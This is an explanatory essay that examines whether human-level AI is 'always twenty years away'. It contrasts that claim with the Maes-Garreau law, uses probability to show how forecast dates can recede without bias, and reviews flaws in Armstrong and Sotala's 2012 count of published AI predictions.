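# Is Human-Level AI Always the Same Number of Years Away? The Constant-Horizon Pattern and the Maes-Garreau Law

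## The two claims and how they differ

The constant-horizon claim and the Maes-Garreau law are two criticisms of the dates people predict for human-level AI, a machine that matches people across cognitive work. The constant-horizon claim, adapted from an old joke about fusion power, is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The Maes-Garreau law concerns the person making the prediction. It says that people expect the technology they hope for to arrive within their lifetimes and, in the usual retelling, only just in time. Writers on AI often cite the two together, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes both as "folk laws". In their strong forms, however, the two claims cannot both be true of the same person.

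### The joke and the claim behind it

The number in the joke varies. Brooks (2014), in *Forever 20 years away*, tells it with twenty years. The thirty-year version appeared in *BusinessWeek* in 1990, but it is older than that, since the physicist Robert L. Park remarked there that people "have been saying" it (*Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, an online history of the phrase). Engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use (Turchi 2022, *Fusion power's future*). People still make the joke about AI. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) reprinted a sceptical 2005 review of a book by the technologist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass human reasoning within decades, and gave it the new subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

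In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote that people in the 1940s often expected machines with general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected arrival date had since been "receding at a rate of one year per year".

The predicted date is the calendar year in which a forecaster says the event will happen, and the horizon is the number of years from when the prediction is made to that date. When the economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, the horizon was twenty years and the predicted date was 1980. If the horizon is constant, the predicted date moves one year later for every year that passes, whereas if the predicted date is fixed, the horizon shrinks by one year each year.

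Mixing up the predicted date with the number of years away causes a lot of confusion. Under a constant horizon, the date keeps moving later while the number of years away stays the same. So when one critic complains that forecasters keep changing their answer and another that they always give the same one, both may be describing the same pattern.

Some versions of the claim are also stricter than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias" that appears whenever experts are asked. That wording goes back to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which found only that 15 to 25 years was the most common distance in a collection of published predictions. A ten-year band can also include predictions whose date stays fixed. Someone who predicted 2025 in both 2000 and 2010 gave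 horizons of 25 and then 15 years, both within the band.

Bostrom argues that forecasters choose twenty years rather than fifty because it suits them. The date is near enough to get attention and far enough off that a string of breakthroughs, now only vaguely imaginable, might have happened by then. Shorter forecasts are easier to check, because most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use. Bostrom adds that twenty years may be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment if the prediction fails.

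### Which event, and which date

A change in the predicted date is only meaningful if the predicted event stays the same, and definitions of human-level AI vary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual recent name for roughly what older writers called human-level AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses the term for systems that match human intelligence across all the cognitive tasks people can perform, in contrast to narrow AI, which does one task or a few, such as transcribing speech. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote that definition as one of many and argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build it.

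Forecast dates from different surveys are hard to compare because the questions differ. In the surveys Bostrom reported, the question was about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey of AI researchers, it was about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent could reasonably expect those two events to be decades apart. If the two questions are asked ten years apart, the forecast date will appear to move even if nobody has changed their mind.

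Comparing forecasts also requires choosing which year to take from each. Many older predictions consist of a single year. More careful forecasters give probabilities. The researchers in that later survey, for example, gave the event a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The natural date to compare from year to year is the median, the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50 per cent chance of having happened, here 2047. Quoting the 10 per cent date in one year and the median in the next would show a twenty-year slip even if the forecast had not changed.

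### The slope test

An invented example shows how to tell the patterns apart. Suppose that in 1970, and again in 1990 and 2010, the same five forecasters each predict when human-level AI will arrive. The table gives their predicted dates, with the horizon in brackets.

| Year of forecast | Constant horizon | Fixed date | Slow slip | Fast slip | Brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1990 (20) | 2030 (60) | 2000 (30) | 1980 (10) | 2050 (80) |
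| 1990 | 2010 (20) | 2030 (40) | 2015 (25) | 2005 (15) | 2040 (50) |
| 2010 | 2030 (20) | 2030 (20) | 2030 (20) | 2030 (20) | 2030 (20) |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.5 |

In 2010 all five forecasters predict human-level AI in 2030, twenty years away. You need their earlier forecasts to tell the one who has kept the same date for forty years from the one who has postponed it every time.

A graph of that history has the year of each statement on the horizontal axis and the predicted date on the vertical axis. The slope is the number of years the predicted date moves for each year that passes. A constant horizon gives a slope of 1, and a fixed date gives a slope of 0. If the slope is above 1, the predicted date moves later by more than a year each year. If it is below 0, the forecaster is moving the date earlier.

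When the slope is between 0 and 1, the predicted date moves back but the horizon still shrinks, because the horizon changes each year by the slope minus one. The slow slipper in the table has put the date back twice, by fifteen years each time, which looks like a poor record. But its slope is 0.75, so its horizon shrinks by a quarter of a year every year. At that rate, the twenty years left in 2010 would run out after eighty, in 2090. With a slope of exactly 1, they would never run out. So "the date keeps slipping" and "it never gets any closer" are separate claims, and only a slope of 1 or more supports the second, more serious one.

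Real cases can have slopes above 1 or below 0. Turchi, who spent sixty years in plasma physics, remembers that the fusion reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old and twenty years away when they were twenty years old. The predicted date therefore moved two decades later in one decade, a slope of 2. This is one physicist's memory of briefings, not a count of documents, but it shows that a forecast can slip faster than "always twenty years away" implies. In the AI survey, the aggregate median date moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2060 in the 2022 round and 2047 in 2023. The slope was about −0.17 between 2016 and 2022, close to a fixed date, and −13 over the following year. The horizon shrank from forty-five years to thirty-eight and then to twenty-four.

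### The Maes-Garreau law

The other claim comes from Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, who set it out in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on the blog The Technium. Kelly named it after Pattie Maes, an AI researcher and professor at the MIT Media Lab, and Joel Garreau, a longtime *Washington Post* reporter and editor who wrote *Radical Evolution* (2005), a book about technologies that alter human beings. Maes noticed that a group of male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They thought this would become possible soon after the first superhuman AI, and the dates they gave clustered just before the years in which they could expect to die. Maes presented this pattern in a 1993 talk. By Kelly's account, Garreau saw the same hope in predictions about other technologies, where people tend to expect an invention within their own lifetimes once it seems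 achievable.

Kelly used these observations to define the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive, which he set one year short of the author's life expectancy. He then proposed the Maes-Garreau law: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau ..."

Taken literally, this is a weak claim. It covers only favourable predictions, and only most of them, and any date before death will do. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty satisfies it by predicting any date up to forty-nine years away. People usually repeat a much stronger version, in which the date falls close to the end of the forecaster's life. Armstrong and Sotala tested a strong form, in which a prediction fits perfectly if its date is exactly when the author is expected to die. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also takes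 "toward the end of their lifetimes" as the law, and treats the finding that many people expect AI at some point before they die as a very weakened version. Kelly's post contains both versions, the weak one in the wording of the law and the strong one in Maes's story.

Kelly's post also offers two reasons for the pattern. The first is the wish to be saved. AI Impacts observes that this reason should apply best to inventions that might save a person from death, such as mind copying, and less obviously to human-level AI. The second is that people find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, so the futures they can picture fall within their own lifetimes. This reason would apply to ordinary technologies as well as miraculous ones, but it doesn't explain why predicted dates would bunch in the last few years of life.

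### Where the claims conflict

If the horizon is constant, it does not depend on the forecaster's age, so a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old forecasting in the same year would both predict human-level AI in, say, twenty years. Under the strong Maes-Garreau claim, the horizon equals the forecaster's remaining years of life, so it shrinks by a year for each year of age.

Under the strong Maes-Garreau claim, a forecaster born in 1950 with a life expectancy of eighty predicts in 1970, 1990 and 2010 that human-level AI will arrive in 2030. This is the fixed-date column of the table, with a slope of 0. In practice the slope would be a little above 0, because people who reach seventy can expect to live to a later age than they could at birth. Under a constant horizon of twenty years, the same person predicts 1990, then 2010, then 2030. The claims also differ for people of different ages forecasting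 in the same year. In 2010, a thirty-year-old predicts 2060 and a sixty-year-old predicts 2030 under the strong Maes-Garreau claim, while both predict 2030 under the constant horizon.

The weak form of the Maes-Garreau law, which only requires the predicted date to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, is easier to reconcile with a constant horizon. Forecasters under about sixty can predict human-level AI in twenty years and expect to live to see it, so their predictions also fit Kelly's wording. Older forecasters' predictions can't fit both claims.

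The two claims need not conflict, however, when a catalogue holds only one prediction from each person. Suppose every forecaster makes a single prediction at age sixty and expects to die at eighty. One born in 1910 predicts in 1970 that AI will arrive in 1990, one born in 1930 predicts in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010, and one born in 1950 predicts in 2010 that it will arrive in 2030. Plotted together, these predictions match the constant-horizon column exactly, with a slope of 1. But each one also fits the strong Maes-Garreau claim, and none of the forecasters moved a date. A constant horizon across many forecasters therefore does not show that any of them keeps postponing. To find out, one needs the forecasters' ages, or several forecasts from the same person.

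Bostrom's remark about careers also makes the two claims harder to tell apart. If forecasters choose twenty years because that is how long they have left to work, then the horizon depends on age, and a researcher five years from retirement should name a much closer date than a new graduate. Armstrong and Sotala give the same explanation for the perpetual fifteen to twenty-five years, that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong within a current career. This explanation fits forecasters in mid-career, but for others it predicts something closer to a Maes-Garreau law, with retirement in place of death.

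### Why the distance matters

If forecasters always place human-level AI the same number of years away, their forecasts carry little information about how close it is. Suppose they say "five years" 60 per cent of the time when AI is five years off, and also 60 per cent of the time when it is fifty years off. A listener who thought those two cases equally likely before hearing the forecast should still think so afterwards. If forecasters said "five years" only 20 per cent of the time in the fifty-year case, hearing it would make the near case three times as likely as the far one. The forecast is informative to the extent that those percentages differ, and they don't differ if forecasters give the same horizon regardless of research progress.

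The question has become pressing because the horizons in public debate are now much shorter than twenty years. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, which also describes forecasts lengthening again later that year. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses Musk of moving an "end of next year" prediction from 2025 to 2027, though the later statement sets a different test. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and judged most of them too slow. Those forecasts covered nearer-term abilities, not the arrival of AGI, but most of them expected progress later than it came, while the joke is about forecasts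 that expect it too early.

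## What a receding date would prove, and what it would not

A forecaster can reason correctly and still push back the date for human-level AI every year. Each year that passes without it rules out one possible date, so the middle of the remaining dates is later than before. How much later depends on what the forecaster believed at the start. A receding date therefore doesn't prove that forecasters are fooling themselves or their audience, as people who bring up the constant horizon usually suggest.

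### Three dates that recede without error

Suppose a forecaster in 1980 is sure that human-level AI will arrive within forty years and thinks each of those years equally likely. The median date is 2000. If AI hasn't arrived a year later, thirty-nine years are left and the median moves half a year later. By 2000, if it still hasn't arrived, the median is 2010. The horizon has still shrunk from twenty years to ten, and the median can never go past 2020.

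A second forecaster thinks that, as long as AI has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the coming year (the hazard rate) is always 3.5 per cent. The chance that AI is still missing after t years is then e^(−0.035t), which falls to one half when t equals ln 2 / 0.035, or about 19.8 years. Because a year without AI leaves the hazard rate unchanged, the median is about twenty years away in 1980, in 2000 and in 2050, as in the joke.

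The third forecaster goes by the rule "it has lasted n years, so expect n more". The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott defended a rule of this kind, in which the chance that something lasts for at least Y times its present age again is 1/(1+Y). It has an even chance, then, of lasting as long again. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical assessment of the rule, applies it to *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Under the rule, the journal had a one-in-two chance of lasting more than 123 further years and a one-in-five chance of lasting more than 492. Lindy's law is similar but uses the average instead of the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines it as the rule that a thing's expected remaining life is proportional to its present age.

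The table gives the three forecasters' median dates for as long as human-level AI has not arrived. The third forecaster is thinking of a research programme that began in 1960.

| Year of forecast | Every year to 2020 equally likely | Steady hazard of 3.5 per cent | Lasted n years, expect n more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 1990 | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2040 |
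| 2010 | 2015 | 2030 | 2060 |
| Slope | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The last column matches the fusion briefings that Turchi remembers. He describes fusion as a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". He suspects that until a technology leaves its early, exploratory stage, predictions about it depend more on optimism than on facts. He thinks electric rocket propulsion got past that stage partly because engineers could build and test new versions quickly, which gave them a measure of progress other than elapsed time.

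Gott's rule is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing but a thing's age. Gott counted his forecast of how much longer *Nature* would be published as a success, but its 95 per cent range was about 3 to 4,800 years. The critical assessment points out that anyone could have given a range that wide. A fairer test would look at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long survival.

Still, a forecaster can get a slope above 1 without Gott's rule, just by being unsure of the hazard rate. Suppose they think the rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 2 per cent a year. The median arrival date is then about fourteen years away. If ten years pass without human-level AI, the higher rate looks much less plausible, because it would probably have produced AI by then, and the median is now about twenty years away. The median date has moved roughly sixteen years later in ten years, although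 the forecaster has handled the evidence correctly.

Real forecasts behave the same way. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast of transformative AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*. Transformative AI here means, roughly, systems that could take over the world if their goals were wrong, or could double the pace of technological progress. By Ord's account, the forecast implies a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35 per cent in the next term, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. If the chance is spread evenly within each term, the median falls in the summer of 2031. If January 2029 comes without transformative AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else, the remaining 72 points are rescaled to 100 per cent and the median moves to the spring of 2033. A critic would see a slip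 of nearly two years, although Kokotajlo had not changed his mind.

By the same logic, a forecaster who never moves the date needs to explain why. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) illustrates this with life spans. Somebody who expects Americans to live to 79 has to predict a little more than 79 for a person who is already 79. A forecaster who gives the same answer however much time has passed must therefore be shifting towards shorter durations. So a person who said 2030 in the year 2000 and says it again in 2029 needs to have seen a lot of encouraging evidence in between.

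### What must not drift

The probability that AI arrives by some fixed year follows a stricter rule. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose the hazard is 10 per cent a year, so the chance of arrival within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A year later, there is a 10 per cent chance that AI has come, which makes the probability 100 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance that it hasn't, which leaves four years and a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent. The weighted average is 41 per cent, the same as the original forecast.

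For any kind of news, if a forecaster's beliefs obey the laws of probability, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise, the forecaster would already have a reason to change it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

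The average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities must equal today's probability, but the direction of the next revision can still be predictable. In the example, the forecaster will revise downwards nine times in ten. If AI doesn't arrive within the five years, the probabilities run 41, 34, 27, 19, 10 and 0, which looks like a forecaster reluctantly backing down. This is the most likely outcome, with a 59 per cent chance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about the risk from AI, calls it a common misconception that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update. The rule does limit the size of a predictable change. A person who gives something a 10 per cent chance today cannot consistently think it more likely than not that they will later give it over 20 per cent, because then the average of their future probabilities would be above 10.

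Critics of AI forecasts are also judging them in a world where human-level AI had not arrived when the forecasts fell due, so they see only revisions in one direction. The big upward jump that balances those revisions happens in histories where human-level AI did arrive, and where nobody would be complaining that the date keeps receding.

For dates, the result depends on which date a forecaster reports. The average date, which weights each possible year by its probability, follows the same rule as the probabilities. With a hazard of 3.5 per cent a year, the average wait is 1/0.035, or 28.6 years. A year without arrival has a chance of about 96.5 per cent and makes the average date one year later, while arrival has a chance of about 3.5 per cent and makes it about 28 years earlier, so the two changes balance on average. The same forecaster's median date is less than twenty years away, so arrival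 brings it forward by less, and on average it moves about 0.3 years later every year. Most forecasters report medians, and even a perfect forecaster's median would slip on average.

News other than the event itself should also move the forecast date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model in which AI speeds up AI research. Improvements come at random moments, and each one makes the next come sooner on average, until progress in the model becomes infinite at some finite date. One simulated run follows a forecaster who knows every parameter of the model. The forecast date drifts gradually later while the forecaster waits and jumps earlier at each improvement. With the settings they use, where each improvement doubles the AI's capability, the first improvement takes 4.5 months on average and moves the date 4.5 months earlier, so a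 wait of average length leaves the date where it began. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI, but the run gives a good idea of how an honest forecast can slip.

If the forecaster isn't sure how strongly each improvement speeds up the next, and thinks the effect might be close to zero, the average wait becomes infinite, even when the forecaster is certain that the effect is positive and the date will come. The chance of still waiting after a long time t falls only in proportion to 1/t, so someone who has waited that long, and has learned nothing else, has an even chance of waiting as long again. Gott's rule therefore also follows from uncertainty about a rate.

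### How much a missed date proves

A forecaster who gives a median date expects it to pass without the event half the time. Even if bias made such a miss certain, it would be only twice as likely from a biased forecaster as from an unbiased one, so a single miss is weak evidence that can at most double the odds of bias. The evidence from repeated misses multiplies, provided the forecast periods don't overlap. If a field gave a median of twenty years in 1950, 1970 and 1990 and missed every time, the chance of that without bias would be one in eight, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Shorter horizons can be tested sooner. An unbiased forecaster who gives five successive two-year medians has a one in thirty-two chance of missing them all, and the test takes only a decade.

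Many forecasters provide much stronger evidence than one only if they forecast different events. If a hundred people all said in 1960 that human-level AI would come by 1980, its failure to arrive proved them all wrong at once, and they count for little more than one forecaster. But if a hundred forecasters give median dates for a hundred unrelated technologies and eighty of the technologies come late, luck is no longer a sensible explanation.

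The other strong evidence is slippage that an outsider can predict. Suppose somebody can say in January that a group's probability of AI by 2030 will be lower on average in December, even after counting the chance that AI arrives or a breakthrough raises the number. Then the group has broken the rule about averages and should have used the lower number in January. Luck could explain one such case, but not the same pattern across many groups and questions.

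The economists Augenblick and Rabin turn the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), which compares how much a person's probabilities move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. They prove that the two amounts are equal on average for a rational person, so by the time the answer is known, the expected movement equals the starting uncertainty. In the five-year example, the starting uncertainty is 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.24. Total movement is only 0.03 if there is no arrival and the probability falls to zero, and 0.35 if arrival comes in the first year. The average over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.24.

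Two of their results are important for arguments about AI dates. Very large swings in one person's forecasts can show that the person is irrational. For example, a rational person who starts at 50 per cent has less than a one in twenty chance of swinging eleven times between 25 and 75. But no single run of small changes can show this, including the steady downward revisions that people complain about. That takes many such runs, from questions whose answers are now known.

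A forecast that consists only of an expected value doesn't show how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster had in mind. For any sequence of such forecasts, there is therefore some honest way of learning that would make the sequence very likely. Most old predictions about AI are even less informative, because they consist of a single year with no indication of whether it is an average, a median or the most likely date. A list of such years can be a reason to suspect bias, but it can't prove it.

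The test does find errors when forecasters give probabilities on enough questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20 per cent more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. People who changed their minds too much on one question tended to do so on others. Because the questions were political, we can't infer from this result which way AI forecasters err.

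### Why the horizon might stay the same

If forecasters really do keep human-level AI a constant number of years away, one innocent explanation, as the arithmetic above shows, is that its chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, stays the same. Other explanations reflect worse on the forecasters, and each has different implications for what else should be true.

The best-known explanation is the career incentive, the wish to avoid a public failure before retirement. If that is the main cause, horizons should depend on age and differ in anonymous answers, where nobody can be embarrassed, and people with no professional stake in AI shouldn't show the pattern at all. But Armstrong and Sotala found that non-experts, including journalists and other writers, favoured much the same horizon as experts did. A writer might still like twenty years because, as Bostrom noted, it grabs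 attention, but that motive has little to do with careers.

A lack of feedback is a less interesting explanation but probably a more important one. People get good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala drew on decades of research by psychologists, including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, to list the features that separate tasks experts do well from tasks they do badly.

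| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
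| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala think only one feature clearly favours people who predict the arrival of human-level AI: everyone expects and tolerates errors. They aren't sure whether AI counts as a thing or as behaviour. The lack of feedback is the worst problem, since most experts will never find out how their prediction turned out in time to learn from it. Forecasters could gain some of the favourable features by splitting the problem up or making interim predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala were surprised how few did. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, from an online group that read Bostrom's book, notes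 that the list of features doesn't show how much harder AI is to predict than other things, or how accurate anyone should expect to be.

Missing feedback also doesn't explain why the predicted horizon is twenty years. On its own, it implies that predictions will be scattered, that experts will do no better than amateurs, and that nobody will improve over the years. It lets a bias persist once something else has caused it. It also implies that the same people should do better on questions that resolve within months.

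### The radioactive atom

The standard illustration of the innocent explanation is an atom of promethium-145, which has a half-life of about 17.7 years. However long the atom has already existed, the median time until it decays is 17.7 years and the average is about 25. A predicted date that stays the same distance away doesn't count against physicists, so, the argument goes, it shouldn't count against people who forecast AI.

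The reply shows that a constant horizon can be honest, but I don't think it excuses most AI forecasters. Physicists say in advance that the date will recede, and they give the chance for each year instead of naming one. AI forecasters usually haven't done either. Physicists also know the rate, because they have counted decays in samples with enormous numbers of atoms. There is no comparable sample for human-level AI, so its hazard rate is a guess, and a long quiet period ought to lower that guess, as in the example with two possible rates. A forecaster who has said "twenty years" for forty years needs to have seen encouraging evidence in the meantime to justify not giving a longer estimate.

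Asking forecasters about the near and distant future as well is a simple way to check whether they believe in a steady hazard. A hazard of 3.5 per cent a year, which puts the median about twenty years away, implies a 10 per cent chance of AI within three years and a 25 per cent chance that it takes more than forty. Someone who says "twenty years" but sees no chance of AI in the next three does not believe in a steady hazard.

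That other belief may be sensible. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, meaning progress from work and money, which people estimate fairly well, from insight, meaning new ideas, which they can hardly estimate at all. Bostrom adds that any technology that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. A forecaster might therefore think human-level AI needs one missing idea, with about a 14 per cent chance of turning up in any year, followed by fifteen years of engineering. The median wait for the idea is five years, so the median for AI is twenty, and it stays at twenty for as long as the idea is missing. Once the idea arrives, the date should stop receding. If it keeps receding after the forecaster has announced that the key idea is here, this defence no longer works.

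### One person's dates and everybody's dates

The remaining explanation is that early dates get more publicity, which doesn't require anyone to have moved a date or held a strange belief. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) gives several reasons. People mostly state views they think others don't hold, which favours very short and very long predictions. Somebody who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than somebody who expects it in a hundred. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so the people best placed to make a credible prediction tend to predict early dates.

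The person who collects the predictions can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a computer can pass for human in conversation. An early dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. The same dataset included several estimates of seventy years from a group who had apparently chosen between "within seventy years", "much later" and "never", and left out the other answers. When predictions are selected this way, the date in the question largely determines the result. A subtler form of this bias can occur even when the collector is careful. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will have a reason to mention it.

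AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where these pressures should be weaker, and roughly estimated that the medians differed by less than a decade. That is too small for publicity to account for all of a twenty-year horizon, but publicity could still produce the pattern of a receding date. Suppose ten people expect AI in 1970, 1980, and so on to 2060, and none of them ever changes their mind. The press reports only dates between ten and thirty years away. In 1960 it reports 1970, 1980 and 1990, which average 1980. In 1980 the average is 2000, and in 2000 it is 2020. The average published date has moved a year per year for forty years, even though no forecaster has changed their prediction.

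The explanations can be told apart only when the same people forecast the same event more than once. If publicity causes the pattern, each person's date stays roughly the same while the names in the newspapers change. A forecaster who always picks the year of retirement also keeps the same date, so the career incentive, taken strictly, can't explain someone who says "twenty years" throughout a working life. A forecaster who believes in a steady hazard moves the date a year later for each quiet year and brings it forward after a breakthrough. Someone who gets no feedback and doesn't learn might do anything, but the date shouldn't respond much to developments in the field.

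## The 2012 count of 95 published predictions, and its correction

Armstrong and Sotala's fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range rests on a single count of published predictions. In 2016, four years after publishing it, they accepted that one of their main findings, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Other people have since recoded the predictions, cut the list from 95 to 65 and looked into who made them. The predictions still cluster around twenty years, but less strongly than usually claimed, and the list provides very little evidence about the decades between 1970 and the 1990s.

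### How statements became dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI going back to 1950. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the search and later criticised the resulting list. The Singularity Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for the search.

Wang and Potter found 257 predictions, including claims with no date, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive, and few of those gave a year by which it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Armstrong therefore reduced each of the 95 to one year, which he called its median estimate. Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data* gives the rules he used.

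| What the predictor gave | The year Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50 per cent chance | That year |
| The opinions of several experts | The date of the median expert |
| Only a date for a weaker or stronger kind of AI | That date, uncorrected |

Turning vague phrases into dates required judgement. "Within thirty years" could be read as a range and recorded as its midpoint, fifteen years away, or read as a deadline thirty years away. Similarly, "during this century", written in 2005, could become 2052 or 2100. These choices matter because the best-known result depends on how many predictions fall within a ten-year band.

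Armstrong did not adjust the dates for weaker and stronger kinds of AI. The list had few of either, in roughly equal numbers, so he expected the errors to cancel. Differing definitions affect the rest of the list too. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, found in *Update on all the AI predictions* (2015) that some predictors had in mind a near-perfect replica of a person, while others meant only software that could undercut a human worker.

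Armstrong put the data online in two versions, one without his own estimates, and invited other people to choose their coding rules in advance and produce a second set of estimates. The list includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he classed as non-expert and no longer stood by.

### The clump at twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala sorted the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Of these, 21 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 non-expert predictions (39 per cent) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Together they make up 34 of the 95, or just over a third.

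So nearly two-thirds of the predictions lay outside the band. Experts often differed by fifty years, and Armstrong and Sotala took this disagreement as strong evidence that the experts weren't predicting well. They called the cluster of predictions inside the band only "weak evidence" that experts prefer to predict AI at that distance.

The paper's abstract says the most common predictions were 15 to 25 years away, but the count in the text covers 16 to 25. The difference could matter because predictions of exactly fifteen years would be left out of the count. Fifteen is a round number that people like to name, and a coder who treats "within thirty years" as a range would record its midpoint, also fifteen.

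Armstrong also chose the band after seeing the data. In *AI timeline predictions*, the blog post that first reported the results, Armstrong (2012) described the stereotype he was testing as 20 to 30 years. The histogram didn't fit that range very well, and he observed that 15 to 25 would fit better. A band drawn around the tallest part of an uneven histogram will contain more predictions than chance would put there, so the size of the clump somewhat overstates the support for the claim.

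Armstrong and Sotala counted 34 of the 95 predictions in the band from 15 to 25 years. There is no standard way to estimate how many would fall there if forecasters had no special liking for twenty years, so this calculation is only an illustration. People who have little idea when something will happen may think in ratios, so that the step from 5 years to 10 feels as large as the step from 40 to 80. If horizons were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 80 years, the share between 15 and 25 years would be ln(25/15) / ln(80/5), or 0.51 / 2.77, which is 18 per cent, or about 17 of the 95 predictions.

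On this benchmark, the clump is about twice as large as expected, but the benchmark depends heavily on the endpoints. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable date when nobody can see a clear path, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless the forecaster has a particular obstacle in mind. If horizons were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 50 years, 32 per cent of them would fall between 15 and 25, which is almost what Armstrong and Sotala found. The clump around 20 years would then need no separate explanation, because 20 is near the middle of the range that people find respectable, a little below the geometric midpoint of 22.

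Muehlhauser's suggestion is still a criticism of forecasters. If people keep predicting human-level AI in 10 to 50 years whatever is happening in AI research, their predicted dates will keep moving later, though less regularly than "always twenty years" implies.

### Predictions that had already failed

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the full list with the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012. Most of the failed predictions were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field collapsed. Their horizons looked much like those of the whole list, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

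The comparison has a selection problem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which means a horizon of less than 52 years for a prediction made in 1960 but less than 12 for one made in 2000. A forecaster who said "thirty years" in 2000 may have been just as wrong as one who said "ten", but nobody could have known that by 2012.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains the consequence with a simple scenario. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have the ten-year and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year prediction from 2000. Half of these six failures had a ten-year horizon, compared with a third of all the predictions. The failed predictions therefore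 have shorter horizons on average than the full list, even though forecasters chose the same horizons every time.

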